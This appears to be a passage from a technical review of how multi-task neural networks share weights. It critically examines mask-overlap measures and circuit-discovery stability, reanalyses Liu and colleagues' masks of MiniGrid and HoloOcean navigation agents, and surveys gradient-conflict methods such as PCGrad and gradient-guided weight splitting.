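The first two errors can combine to produce a large overlap between tasks that need none of the same weights. Suppose two tasks each need 100 of 1,000 weights, with none in common, and the penalty is so weak that each mask also retains 80% of the 900 weights its task doesn't need, for a total of 820. If the unneeded weights are retained at random, the IoU is 0.69, the same as the baseline for masks of this size. But if both masks retain the same 640 of the 800 weights that neither task needs, the IoU is 0.95, far above the baseline.

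This could happen because a weight that affects neither task gets no gradient from the task loss. Whether the mask keeps it depends on the penalty, the length of training and the starting value of its logit. Two masks with the same starting values may therefore keep the same useless weights. A sweep over the penalty should expose the problem. As the penalty rises, the useless weights should disappear and the IoU in this example should fall toward zero, while weights that both tasks need remain until performance drops.

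Some researchers instead give each weight a score and keep those above a cut-off. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026), which studies a network trained on five sequence-calculation rules, sets the cut-off at the 0.75 quantile for every rule. This makes the masks equal in size and easier to compare, but the mask for a task that needs few weights will also include weights it doesn't need. Researchers who use this method therefore also need to test several cut-offs.

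Scores that depend on the size of the initial weights can also inflate the overlap. In the extreme case, where the score is just a weight's absolute value, every task gets the same mask, and shuffling would make this overlap look highly significant. Repeating the comparison in networks with different initial weights won't remove the bias, but it can show whether the same pairs of tasks consistently overlap more than others.

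### One task, many subnetworks

If a network has more than one subnetwork that can do a task, as the arithmetic network seemed to have for addition, low overlap between the crab and shell masks doesn't show that the tasks need different weights.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. In one network with two hidden layers of three units, they found 85 different subnetworks that perfectly computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They also counted the ways to interpret the units in such subnetworks as logic gates. The median number of these interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, even though the search covered only the sparser subnetworks. The median fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, up to four. Multi-task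 agents may therefore have fewer alternative solutions than single-task agents of the same size, although results from networks this small are weak evidence for that.

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, where researchers look for "circuits", which are subnetworks made of connections between large components such as attention heads, rather than of single weights. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the total, and both performed the task perfectly. They shared only 96 connections, an IoU of 4.1%.

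Chen and colleagues call this close to chance and conclude that there is no single mechanism for the task. The first claim is somewhat overstated, since the circuits overlapped about twice as much as the 1.9% that the formula above gives for unrelated circuits, despite the penalty. Removing either circuit also reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%, roughly the level of guessing, even though most of the other circuit was still in place. This is partly because the search favoured circuits whose removal breaks the task, but the result is hard to reconcile with two fully independent mechanisms.

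In 20 searches from random starts without the penalty, only 20 connections appeared in every circuit, 0.30% of all those found. Even so, some connections were clearly selected more often than others. Each circuit had about 3% of the connections, so by chance none would be expected in all 20 circuits, and together the circuits would cover about 15,000 connections rather than the 6,560 they did. Chen and colleagues also found three connections that achieved 86.7% accuracy by themselves, though removing any one of them from the full model had almost no effect. The evidence is strong that a task's circuit isn't unique, but much weaker that circuits for one task have no common core.

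The stability of a mask also depends on what the masked network has to match. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues found a minimum IoU of 0.34 between circuits from repeated searches when the circuits had to reproduce the model's full output distribution, and 0.06 when they only had to get the task right. Liu and colleagues' masked networks have to match all the Q-values, which resembles the stricter target, so their masks may well be more repeatable than masks trained only to preserve the agent's choices. Nobody seems to have tested this on an agent.

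### Repeated masks as a ceiling

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows how repeated searches for circuits can change a conclusion. Language models had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. The task was the same throughout, but the words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture. For each of these five conditions, the researchers extracted three circuits from each of five models.

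In the largest model, circuits for different bands had a mean IoU of 0.37, but circuits for the same band reached only 0.39, so nearly all the difference came from the search itself. Of the connections that seemed specific to one band, 1–2% appeared in all three searches, compared with 57–82% of those common to all conditions. Adding one band's "specific" connections to the common core also helped the other bands 81–97% as much as their own. Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization. As a positive control, they trained small models on a task whose two rules demonstrably used different components, and the same procedure detected the difference.

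This suggests a stricter test for calling an agent's weights task-specific. The weights should recur in repeated masks for one task and matter more to that task than to others.

The overlap between repeated masks for the same task sets a ceiling, and shuffled masks set a floor. In the invented network, tasks A and B have an IoU of 0.67 and a floor of 0.33. If repeated masks for A had an IoU of 0.93, the average in the image classifiers of Csordás and colleagues, the overlap between A and B would be a little over halfway from the floor to the ceiling. If the repeated masks reached only 0.70, the masks for A and B would be almost as similar as two masks for the same task.

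The repeats should vary the data as well as the starting values. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, reran the circuit search on 100 resamples of the examples and found that small changes in data or settings can produce very different circuits. They recommend reporting stability routinely. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes the same instability when equivalent examples replace the originals, and proposes stability guarantees. Some of the variation is avoidable. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a different way of scoring connections produced circuits that were at least as stable under resampling and at least as faithful to the model.

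### Removal tests and different seeds

Removing the shared weights, much as in the inverted-mask test, shows whether both tasks depend on them. The effect is usually compared with that of removing an equal number of random weights, but *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows in small language models that this comparison isn't enough. Setting 12 selected units to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing 12 random units had almost no effect. But replacing the selected units' values with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because the units supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question.

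An agent could also have weights like this, which are needed to keep activity in a normal range but carry no information about crabs or shells. They would be globally shared and would pass a removal test, but this would not show that the tasks have a skill in common. Replacing a unit's activity with its value from another state or task can help distinguish such weights from those that implement a shared skill.

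Yavuz also took groups of 12 units that could switch a model's answer and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In the three models, 3 of 10, 7 of 10 and 7 of 8 cases had two subsets with no units in common that could each switch the answer. This was more common when the original answer scored only slightly higher than the alternative. If the same holds for Q-networks, a unique subnetwork would be least likely in states where two actions have nearly equal values.

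A researcher can run all these controls on one trained network, so they can't show whether another network would divide the tasks the same way. Testing that requires training several networks from different random starting weights. Their masks can't be compared directly, because hidden units have no fixed order and the same position can have a different role in each network. The researcher can instead compare summaries, such as the global share in each layer or the ranking of task pairs by overlap. *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (2025) takes this approach, comparing how 20 randomly initialized networks, each made of parts of different sizes, route the same 82 tasks.

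## Which weights a trained navigation agent shares across its tasks

Liu and colleagues applied masks to the navigation agents that Laux and colleagues had trained. They knew of no earlier study of the internals of a contextual multi-task agent. They conclude that the underwater agent uses only about 1.5% of its weights to tell its tasks apart, and that about 85% of those weights are on connections from the context inputs. The 1.5% figure is fairly good evidence that the agent uses the same weights across its tasks, but the 85% figure mostly results from how the agent receives its context and would probably have been high whatever the agent had learned.

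### The two agents

Both agents are double deep Q-networks. An ordinary deep Q-network learns by moving its estimate for an action toward the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the same estimates both pick the next action and value it, the network tends to pick actions whose value it has overestimated. The double version uses two copies of the network, and the learning target becomes

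$$y=r+\gamma\,Q^{-}\big(s',\,\arg\max_{a'}Q(s',a',c),\,c\big)$$

where Q is the network in training, Q⁻ is an older copy of it and s' is the next state. The context c joins the state at the input.

The MiniGrid agent has two hidden layers of 32 units. It observes its immediate surroundings and can move forward, turn right or turn left. Its one-hot context specifies one of six colours. It receives a small reward for moving next to an object of that colour, a large reward for finding all five, and a heavy penalty for hitting a wall or an object of another colour. Laux and colleagues trained one version for a million steps with objects in fixed places and another for five million steps with objects in random places, using ten random seeds for each.

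The HoloOcean agent has two hidden layers of 128 units and searches among 500 organisms of four types. Its training lasted 250,000 steps, with 20 seeds. The agent earns reward only for organisms of the target types, and passing over the others carries no penalty. Its tasks therefore conflict less than those in MiniGrid, where a red ball is the goal in one task and an obstacle in the next. In HoloOcean, a shell is irrelevant while the agent searches for crabs, and a thorough sweep of the area would serve every task.

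### What the comparison with separate experts leaves open

The contextual HoloOcean agent performed about as well as the 20 separate expert networks, both on the training tasks and on 17 unseen tasks. Sixteen of the unseen tasks had diagonal currents, and in the other all four types were wanted. Both the agent and the experts did only slightly worse on the unseen tasks, and Laux and colleagues attribute the small drop to the similarity between the training and test tasks.

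Laux and colleagues kept blue and purple out of training in MiniGrid. The experts got worse on these colours as training went on, while the contextual network stayed at its starting level when objects had fixed places. Laux and colleagues suggest that the contextual network is aware of being in a new context, whereas the experts overconfidently follow the strategies they know. Untrained weights could also explain the result, more simply. The blue input was zero throughout training, so the weights leaving it never received a gradient and kept their random starting values. Switching that input on adds an arbitrary vector to the first hidden layer, and the agent stops heading for the colours it knows. That would avoid many collisions without any skill that transfers to blue.

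The returns therefore don't settle how the network stores its tasks, which is why the masks matter.

### What the masks kept

Liu and colleagues report the figures below for their masks, except for the partially shared weights and the last row, which are calculated here from the other figures.

| | MiniGrid | HoloOcean |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weights removed | 12.82% | 33.37% |
| Globally shared, of the weights kept | 96.84% | 98.23% |
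| Partially shared, of the weights kept | 1.58% | 0.32% |
| Task-specific, of the weights kept | 1.58% | 1.45% |
| Task-specific weights that leave context inputs | 81.25% | 85.46% |
| Task-specific weights elsewhere, of the weights kept | 0.30% | 0.21% |

The percentages for HoloOcean can be converted into counts. About 15,693 of the network's 23,552 weights are in at least one mask. The only whole numbers that fit both reported percentages are 227 task-specific weights, of which 194 are on connections from context inputs. The rest of the network has the other 33 task-specific weights, plus about 50 that are partially shared.

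The input size of the MiniGrid network is not published, but the number of task-specific weights still has an upper limit. Each colour input has 32 outgoing weights, so four masks can contain at most 128 task-specific context weights. If these make up 81.25% of all task-specific weights, fewer than 30 task-specific weights are not context weights.

Liu and colleagues write that each task uses "only a small subset of the overall network capacity", but each mask keeps roughly 86% of the MiniGrid network and 66% of the HoloOcean network.

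### Why the context result is largely built in

A weight that leaves the shell input does nothing during crab-finding, so in the crab mask only the sparsity penalty acts on its logit:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial l_i}=\lambda\,\sigma(l_i)\big(1-\sigma(l_i)\big)>0$$

Gradient descent lowers the weight's logit at every step, so with enough training the mask drops the weight. The octopus mask drops it for the same reason. The weight can be useful only for the shell task. A weight that leaves a one-hot input can therefore end up task-specific or unused, but not shared, however the agent solves its tasks.

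Liu and colleagues observe that weights from context inputs are far more likely to be task-specific than weights from other inputs, and take this as a sign that the network uses its context effectively. But a network with random weights should show the same pattern, because its Q-values also depend on whichever context input is on. Each task's mask would keep some weights from that task's context input and drop the other context weights. Liu and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

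The HoloOcean counts even suggest that an average context weight was less likely to be worth keeping for its own task than an average weight elsewhere was for any task. The four species inputs have 512 outgoing weights. If the masks dropped the inputs of other species, as they should, 194 of these weights survived. That is 38%, or 51% if there were masks only for the crab, shell and octopus tasks that the paper names. In the network as a whole, 67% of weights survived. Context weights dominate the task-specific group because they can't be in any other group, so their share of it is little evidence of their importance.

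Changing the set of tasks would change the share of weights counted as task-specific, even if the network stayed the same. One of the unseen tasks of Laux and colleagues is to find organisms of all four types, with all four species inputs switched on. A mask for that task would probably keep most of the 194 context weights, which would then count as partially shared instead of task-specific. The task-specific share would fall from 1.45% to not much more than 0.2%.

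The context describes the water currents with three ordinary numbers, so a northward and a southward current presumably differ only in the sign of one number. Both tasks would then use the same input, and the weights leaving it would count as shared, even though the agent has to tell north from south just as it has to tell crabs from shells.

The number of task-specific weights even depends on which parameters are stored as weights and which as biases. *Feature-wise transformations* (2018) shows that a context input in effect adds a context-dependent bias to the first hidden layer. Laux and colleagues could have stored one bias vector per species in a table, and the agent would have computed the same Q-values. Because the masks don't apply to biases, the count would then have excluded the 194 context weights, leaving 33 task-specific weights among about 15,500.

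The context weights can serve as a check on the method because each is known to be useless in all tasks but one. A mask that still contains many useless context weights has had too weak a penalty or too little training. The diagrams of Liu and colleagues show each subnetwork depending mainly on its own context input, and only about 50 weights of any kind are partially shared in HoloOcean. The penalty therefore seems strong enough to remove weights with no effect. This check doesn't show whether it also removed weights with a very small effect.

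### How the subnetworks performed

Liu and colleagues ran each subnetwork alone and measured its average return, rescaled by the lowest and highest returns achievable in that environment. In MiniGrid, the subnetworks mostly did best on their own tasks. The red and purple subnetworks lost almost no return on their own tasks, but the blue one was weaker and less consistent.

They interpret the drop on other tasks as specialisation, but the missing context weights are the likelier cause, because outside the context inputs, at most 1.9% of the weights kept are missing from any of the four masks.

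The HoloOcean results fit the paper's conclusions less well. In that environment, the full network tended toward a suboptimal policy and performed about the same on every task. This is consistent with the training scores, which Laux and colleagues plot on an axis labelled from −800 to 400, although finding every wanted organism earns 1,000. The subnetworks performed about as well as the full network on their own tasks, and their performance didn't drop markedly on the other tasks.

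The crab subnetwork should have no weights from the shell input, so it has no information about its target when the task is to find shells. If it still does about as well as the full network on that task, the full network's behaviour can't depend much on which species is the target. The context weights must affect the Q-values, since the masks kept 194 of them, but they may raise or lower all five action values together. For example, if crabs are easier to find than shells, every action is worth more when the target is a crab, and the network can represent this without changing which action has the highest value.

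So the headline figure of 85% comes from the environment where the context seems to affect the agent's behavior least. Liu and colleagues call the role of the context variables critical, but their performance results support that claim only in MiniGrid, if at all.

They propose to follow up by randomly removing context weights from the full network. Removing weights from the crab input can't affect a task in which that input is zero, so half of the outcome is known in advance. The effect on crab-finding would be informative, especially in HoloOcean, where it should be small if the argument above is right. An even simpler test, which needs no mask, would be to switch on the shell input while rewarding the agent for crabs and count how often its actions change.

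### Which colours the agent had practised

The two papers give different training colours for the MiniGrid agent. Liu and colleagues say their network was trained on red, blue, purple and grey objects, and cite Laux and colleagues as the network's source. But Laux and colleagues list red, green, yellow and grey as the training colours, with blue and purple held out for testing. There may have been another training run, or one of the lists may be wrong.

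If blue and purple were held out, two of the four masks describe tasks that the agent never practised. The weights from those two inputs would have kept their random starting values. Reproducing the original Q-values would still require many of these weights, so the masks would include them in the task-specific count. Under the built-in argument, we would expect a high share of context weights for tasks that the network hadn't learned.

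That would make the weak blue subnetwork less surprising. The purple subnetwork's good result could also fit this explanation, because it was judged against the full network, which may itself be poor at finding purple objects. The mismatch matters less for HoloOcean, where training covered all four types of organism.

### What dense masks can show

Unrelated masks of the same density would share about 54% of their used weights across four tasks in MiniGrid and about 19% in HoloOcean, far below the observed 97% and 98%. However, Liu and colleagues report that the masks removed large parts of several rows and columns of the weight matrices, so some units contribute little to any task. If 28 of the 128 units in each HoloOcean hidden layer were idle, dropping them would by itself remove about 34% of the weights. The masks would then have kept nearly all the other weights, and near-total overlap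 among those would be expected. The high overlap may therefore mean only that the tasks use the same units.

That is still a finding, but a mask shows only whether a task keeps a weight, not how much the task relies on it. Suppose the penalty for keeping a weight is λ, and keeping a particular weight lowers the loss by 10λ in the crab task and 1.1λ in the shell task. The weight counts as shared, although it matters about nine times as much for the crab task. If λ were a fifth higher, the shell task would drop the weight, and it would count as specific to the crab task. Liu and colleagues report one set of masks per network and no results for other penalty strengths, so the 98% could hide large differences in how much each task relies on a given weight.

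The choice of states probably raises the overlap too. The masks had to reproduce Q-values on states sampled from the whole state space, not on those the agent visits during its task. The crab and shell masks therefore had to match the original network in much the same situations, including many that neither task would lead to.

Liu and colleagues further argue that the shared weights hold mostly non-redundant structure, since pruning would otherwise have removed them. That doesn't follow for masks of zeros and ones. If two identical hidden units each contribute half of an action's value, they are redundant, because one unit with doubled outgoing weights would do the same job. But a mask can't double a weight, and removing either unit would halve the value, so the mask has to keep both.

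Csordás and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from the amount of sharing unless it is far from a reference value. Their scrambled-digit tasks had a clear reference, because the later layers could have been identical. The reef agents have no comparable reference for what separate learning would look like. Laux and colleagues trained 10 or 20 networks per setting, so masks for several seeds would at least show how stable the figures are. The 33 HoloOcean weights are so few that repeated masks for a single task might differ by that many.

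### What differs outside the context inputs

Excluding the context inputs, at most 1.9% of the weights kept in MiniGrid and 0.5% in HoloOcean are missing from any task's subnetwork. Most of the objections above concern how to interpret this result, not whether it is true of these two networks. If the agent stored a separate solution for each target in its own units, the masks should have shown this, because there is no reason for a task's mask to keep units that the task doesn't use.

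The agent also doesn't seem to use a cruder kind of modularity, in which whole groups of hidden units are reserved for particular species. A context-dependent bias could switch a unit off entirely in some tasks, and the masks for those tasks would then drop all its weights. In HoloOcean, a first-layer unit has 44 weights from the state and 128 to the next layer, or 172 in total. Only about 83 weights outside the context inputs differ between tasks at all, which is fewer than a single unit has.

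For HoloOcean, though, this may be a sign of incomplete learning. For each species, the state contains two detection counts in each of four directions and the fraction still undiscovered, or nine numbers in all. Across four species, these inputs have 4 × 9 × 128 = 4,608 outgoing weights, a fifth of the network. If the agent ignored shells while looking for crabs, it would need the shell readings only for the shell task, and the weights leaving them would be task-specific, but at most 33 are. Either the agent makes little use of these readings in any task, or the readings for unwanted species still affect its Q-values. Shells could help it find crabs if the two live in the same places, but a network that hasn't learned to tell its targets apart would give the same result. The uniform returns suggest that incomplete learning is at least part of the explanation.

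MiniGrid is the better evidence for real sharing. Its four colour tasks conflict, because the agent is penalised for touching the wrong object. The subnetworks' results suggest that the agent's behaviour depends on the colour it has to find, yet it uses nearly the same weights for all four. Plausibly, the agent learned one way of moving through the grid and the context vector changes which objects it approaches. However, the network is tiny, which may explain some of the sharing.

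Networks with a one-hot context don't always share weights heavily across tasks. Csordás and colleagues trained a network on addition and multiplication and specified the task in the same way, but the masks for the two tasks overlapped only partly. Addition and multiplication need different computations, whereas approaching a red ball and approaching a grey one need nearly the same computation with a different target. However, their network also had far wider hidden layers and the masking procedure was different, so the contrast can't be attributed to the tasks alone.

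The location of the task-specific weights also depends on whether the tasks separate at the network's input or its output. The reef agents receive the task at the input and use the same outputs for every task, and their task-specific weights are mostly in the first layer. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* reports the reverse pattern in supervised networks that compute all five rules from the same input and send each answer to its own block of outputs. Across 30 training runs, the early layers of those networks served many rules at once and the deeper layers were more specialised.

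## Why training pushes tasks toward shared or separate weights

The training algorithm computes a gradient from each task's data. The gradient has one number per weight, which gives how fast the task's error would rise if that weight increased. The algorithm adds up the tasks' gradients and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the total error. If two tasks' gradients would move a weight in the same direction, data from each task also helps train the other. If they would move it in opposite directions, the step improves one task and worsens the other, so both might do better with separate weights.

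A weight's gradient is the activity of the unit it leaves multiplied by an error signal at the unit it enters. Two tasks therefore can't push a weight in opposite directions if the unit it leaves is inactive in one of them. In the reef agent, the shell input is inactive during crab-finding, so training can adjust the weights from that input without affecting crab-finding. The weights between the hidden layers receive gradients from every task, so the tasks can interfere there.

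### What sharing saves

D'Eramo and colleagues analysed a network in which each task t has its own input layers w_t and output layers f_t, with shared layers h in between:

$$Q_t(x)=f_t\big(h(w_t(x))\big)$$

Suppose the network learns from n samples of each of T tasks. Their upper bound on its average error in one round of fitting Q-values then has, in simplified form, the shape

$$\text{error}\le\varepsilon^{*}+\frac{a}{\sqrt{n}}+\frac{b}{\sqrt{nT}}+\frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}$$

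Here a, b and c reflect how hard the input, shared and output layers are to learn, and ε* is the lowest average error any network of this form could reach. Only the term for the shared layers shrinks as T grows, because only those layers are trained on every task's data. With four tasks, this term is half what it would be with one, and a single task would need four times as much data to get the same reduction.

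Under the bound, sharing helps most when the hard part is finding good features and each task needs only a small adjustment before and after them. If the tasks need different features, either ε* rises because no common h suits them all, or h has to grow, which raises c. D'Eramo and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between the number of features and the number of tasks.

A lower upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower error. The bound also applies to the network that fits the data best, and the analysis assumes that training finds this network. It therefore doesn't account for any interference between tasks during training.

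In the experiments, sharing usually helped and sometimes made no difference. One network learned four versions of a car-on-a-hill problem with different car masses and action strengths. It came much closer to the optimal Q-values than four separate networks did, and results improved with more tasks. With three simulated robots (a hopper, a walker and a running cheetah), joint training helped the hopper and left the other two about the same.

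A transfer test gives the best evidence that the shared layers had learned something general. D'Eramo and colleagues trained a network on four control problems and reused its shared layers for a fifth, swinging up a two-link arm. When they froze these layers, the new agent got a head start but soon stopped improving. Freezing the layers for ten epochs and then training them worked best. So the features learned on the other tasks were useful for the arm but not sufficient. Because the researchers had built the sharing into the network, these results show that sharing can help, but not that an ordinary network would develop it during training.

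### When gradients oppose each other

The usual measure of agreement between two tasks' gradients is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\phi_{AB}=\frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{\lVert g_A\rVert\,\lVert g_B\rVert}$$

It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular (orthogonal) and −1 when they are exactly opposite. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting if the cosine is negative. Their remedy, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

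$$g_A\leftarrow g_A-\frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{\lVert g_B\rVert^2}\,g_B$$

It does the same for g_B, using the original g_A, and adds the results. If the cosine is zero or positive, PCGrad changes nothing.

In a hypothetical network with two weights, task A would lower its own error by changing them by (6, 2), and task B by (−1, 1). These changes are the negative gradients. Both increase the second weight, but they move the first in opposite directions. The cosine between them is −4/√80, or about −0.45, the same as between the gradients themselves. For a small step, a task's improvement is proportional to the dot product of its negative gradient and the change actually made.

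| Change applied | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Improvement on A | Improvement on B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A's alone | 6 | 2 | 40 | −4 |
| B's alone | −1 | 1 | −4 | 2 |
| Plain sum | 5 | 3 | 36 | −2 |
| PCGrad | 3.6 | 5.2 | 32 | 1.6 |

Adding the two gradients directly makes task B worse because task A's gradient is much larger. PCGrad turns A's change into (4, 4) and B's into (−0.4, 1.2), and their sum improves both tasks, mostly by moving the second weight, which both changes move in the same direction.

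The plain sum still gives a slightly better total, 34 against 33.6. This is why Yu, Kumar and colleagues say that conflict isn't harmful by itself. In their account, it does damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the error surface curves sharply. A realistically sized step then helps the dominant task less, and hurts the other task more, than their gradients predict.

On Meta-World, a SAC agent with PCGrad learned all ten MT10 tasks and about 70% of the MT50 tasks. Without PCGrad, a single network learned fewer than half, with or without separate output layers. Training a separate agent for each task matched PCGrad's success rates but needed about 2 million more samples on MT10 and 15 million more on MT50. The single-network baselines may have been weak, since a network with separate output layers reached 65% on MT10 in *T3S*. PCGrad also did much better than a method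 that pushes the cosines between task gradients toward zero. Since PCGrad does not change gradients that agree, this suggests that the tasks were helping each other as well as interfering.

With more than two tasks, PCGrad checks each task's gradient against the others in random order and removes the parts that conflict. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that the method has no clear objective at each step and that the random order matters a great deal in practice, so removing the conflicting parts may not always be right.

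PCGrad avoids conflict between tasks while keeping every weight shared. Another approach is to give tasks their own weights, for instance by using a mask for each task during training.

### Splitting the weights that tasks disagree about

A cosine describes the whole network, but task gradients may agree on most weights and conflict on a few. Yu, Liu and Turk (2017), in *Multi-task Learning with Gradient Guided Policy Specialization*, measured this disagreement for each weight to decide which weights to share. They first trained one policy network on all tasks, with no input identifying the task. They then computed each task's gradient and, for every weight, its variance across tasks. They kept the low-variance weights shared and gave each task its own copy of the rest, starting from the jointly trained values.

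In the two-weight example, the variance is 12.25 for the first weight and 0.25 for the second, so the first would be split. But variance doesn't exactly measure conflict. Gradients of 10 and 2 have the same sign but a variance of 16, while gradients of 1 and −1 have opposite signs but a variance of only 1.

One test used three one-legged robots of different shapes and sizes, all learning to hop forward. The second used one two-legged robot that had to walk forward in one task and backward in the other. The table gives the final returns, averaged over three runs. In the last three rows, the split came after 400,000 samples of joint training.

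| Policy network | Three hoppers | Two-way walker |
|---|---:|---:|
| All weights shared, no task label | 1,602 | 878 |
| All weights shared, one-hot task label | 1,604 | 801 |
| No weights shared | 2,240 | 967 |
| 25% split, chosen at random | 1,994 | 2,154 |
| 25% split, chosen by disagreement | 2,636 | 2,671 |
| 5% split, chosen by disagreement | 2,408 | 2,773 |

Sharing some of the weights worked better than sharing all or none of them. Without a task label, the network's input doesn't indicate which way the walker should go, and the network learned to stand still. Adding the label alone didn't help, but giving each task its own copy of 5% of the weights more than tripled the return. That network has only about 5% more weights than the fully shared one, so its size can't explain the improvement.

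It is less clear how much it matters which weights are split. In the walker, splitting a random 25% of the weights gave about 70% of the guided split's improvement over full sharing. In the hoppers, it gave under 40%. The experiments covered nine combinations of joint training and splitting, but the random baseline used only the one that worked most consistently. Two of the nine did worse on the hoppers than sharing nothing. With three runs per setting, the ranking of individual settings isn't reliable.

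A third experiment varied task similarity directly. Two hoppers learned together, one with a 15 kg torso and the other with a torso of 3, 8 or 14 kg. Separate policies did better than a single policy when the second torso weighed 3 kg, and the single policy did better when it weighed 14 kg. The guided split was among the best methods in all three cases.

Yu, Liu and Turk split only the policy network. In a preliminary test, splitting the network that estimates future reward brought no notable improvement. Training may therefore push some networks within an agent toward separate weights more than others, which matters when comparing these results with the reef agents' Q-networks.

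### Predicting the environment

Some agents also learn a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next observation and reward after an action. The agent can plan by trying out sequences of actions in this model. Schiewer and Wiskott (2021), in *Modular Networks Prevent Catastrophic Interference in Model-Based Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, compared one large dynamics model for all tasks with a separate model for each task. The second design also had a network that recognises the task and picks the matching model. Both designs had the same total number of trainable parameters.

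The tasks were three mazes on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent saw only the 5 × 5 cells around it, so views from different mazes looked alike. It planned a whole episode of up to 100 steps from the first observation. The two designs did about equally well in the easiest maze, but the isolated models earned significantly more reward in the other two. They also did better in both tasks from the video game Doom, which were shooting a monster and dodging fireballs.

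To find out why, Schiewer and Wiskott generated 64 imagined sequences of 50 steps in each maze and matched every predicted view to the nearest real one. The single model more often produced views that belonged to a different maze, or to none. Sometimes it switched mazes mid-sequence, and the plan then missed real rewards or included rewards that did not exist.

Schiewer and Wiskott had expected sharing to help, as it often does for policies. They say only that transfer between tasks is either absent in dynamics models or outweighed by interference. The imagined sequences suggest a more specific reason. A dynamics model takes its own predictions as input, so predicting the wrong maze once can make every later prediction wrong, while a policy gets a fresh observation each time it acts. Schiewer and Wiskott didn't let the agent replan in the mazes, because real observations might have hidden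 a poor model's mistakes.

However, the single model never received the task as an input. It was trained to output the task's identity, which it had to infer from ambiguous views. A one-hot task input might have prevented much of the drift, so the experiment doesn't show that a contextual dynamics model needs separate weights. The significance tests also use repeated trials as the sample, although the maze results come from only three training runs and the Doom results from one.

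More recent work points to partial separation. *Mixture-of-World Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines shared layers with specialised ones and uses the similarity of tasks' gradients early in training to decide which tasks share an image encoder. One agent for 26 Atari games averaged 110.4% of human performance, compared with 114.2% for 26 separate agents with twice as many parameters in total. Its imagined sequences also mixed up the games less than those of a standard shared model. This model did receive a task embedding, a learned list of numbers that identifies the game.

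### How much conflict recent agents show

Recent studies disagree about how often conflict is the problem. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a single world model on eight Atari games. It mastered Pong, but its performance on harder games such as Seaquest rose and then collapsed, while a growing share of its units became inactive. They attribute this partly to gradients from easy games overwhelming those from hard ones. Adding a task embedding barely helped on the hard games. Reweighting the gradients helped only on some games and made each training step about 40% slower.

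The most effective change was replacing some layers with a mixture of experts, in which each input passes through only a few of several parallel subnetworks. Pu and colleagues found that this reduced gradient conflict, measured by the most negative cosine between any two tasks' gradients, in those layers and in neighbouring ones. On 26 games, the mean score (where 1 is human performance) rose from 0.31 to 0.39, about the same as the 0.38 of separate agents. The median stayed at 0.16, below the separate agents' 0.21, so the gains were concentrated in some of the games.

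Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung (2026), in *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?*, found a setting where separate policies outperformed a shared one despite almost no gradient conflict. Their tasks are successive phases of an episode. In one environment, the agent positions high-altitude communication platforms as demand moves. With 500-step phases, the shared policy's reward fell as the number of phases grew to 20, while the separate policies' reward stayed flat. Yet fewer than 2% of phases had a gradient that pointed against the average. Neither PCGrad nor wider or deeper networks closed the gap.

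The gradients from different phases were close to orthogonal. If M gradients are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between each of them and their average is 1/√M, or 0.71 for two phases and 0.22 for 20. The measured values were 0.675 and 0.195. Loussouarn and colleagues call this gradient dilution, since each phase contributes only a small part of every update. Dilution doesn't obviously explain why separate policies perform better, though. With the same total data, each separate policy gets full-strength updates but only 1/M as many, so it gets roughly the same amount of training.

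Orthogonal gradients also mean that training on one phase wasn't improving performance on the others. When phases are alike, sharing clearly helps. In a pendulum environment with ten identical phases and 5 million steps in total, the shared policy did far better than ten separate ones, which needed at least 10 million steps to approach it. As the researchers moved the phases' target angles apart, the separate policies overtook the shared one about halfway to the maximum difference.

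Results from language models also point to little conflict. *PiKE* (2025) reports that conflicts between data sources are rare in pre-training, so PCGrad performs much like mixing the data. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights by reinforcement learning on one task at a time. The cosine similarity between the total weight changes for different tasks was around 0.00001, roughly what two random directions would give in a space of that size.

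A low cosine similarity between two tasks' gradients can be misleading. Gradients estimated from a few episodes are noisy, and in a large network this noise pushes the cosine toward zero even when the true gradients agree or conflict. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026), a study of supervised models of molecules, found that gradient similarity tracked the relation between tasks well when all tasks used the same molecules, and progressively worse as the overlap shrank. In reinforcement learning, tasks often lead the agent to different states, so a low cosine may reflect the difference in states rather than in what the agent has to do.

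### Whether conflict predicts separation

Nobody seems to have tested whether tasks that conflict during training end up with separate weights. The closest evidence comes from Yu, Liu and Turk, who found that weights with high disagreement are better candidates for splitting than random ones. But they split the weights themselves, so their result doesn't show that the same split would develop in an ordinary network.

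Judging by the masks reported so far, conflicting goals don't guarantee separate weights. The MiniGrid agent's colour tasks share nearly all their weights even though their rewards conflict. Separation can also arise between tasks with the same function. In the supervised networks of Csordás and colleagues, two identical sums ended up with almost independent weights, apparently because of how the inputs and outputs were wired. Neither study measured gradients.

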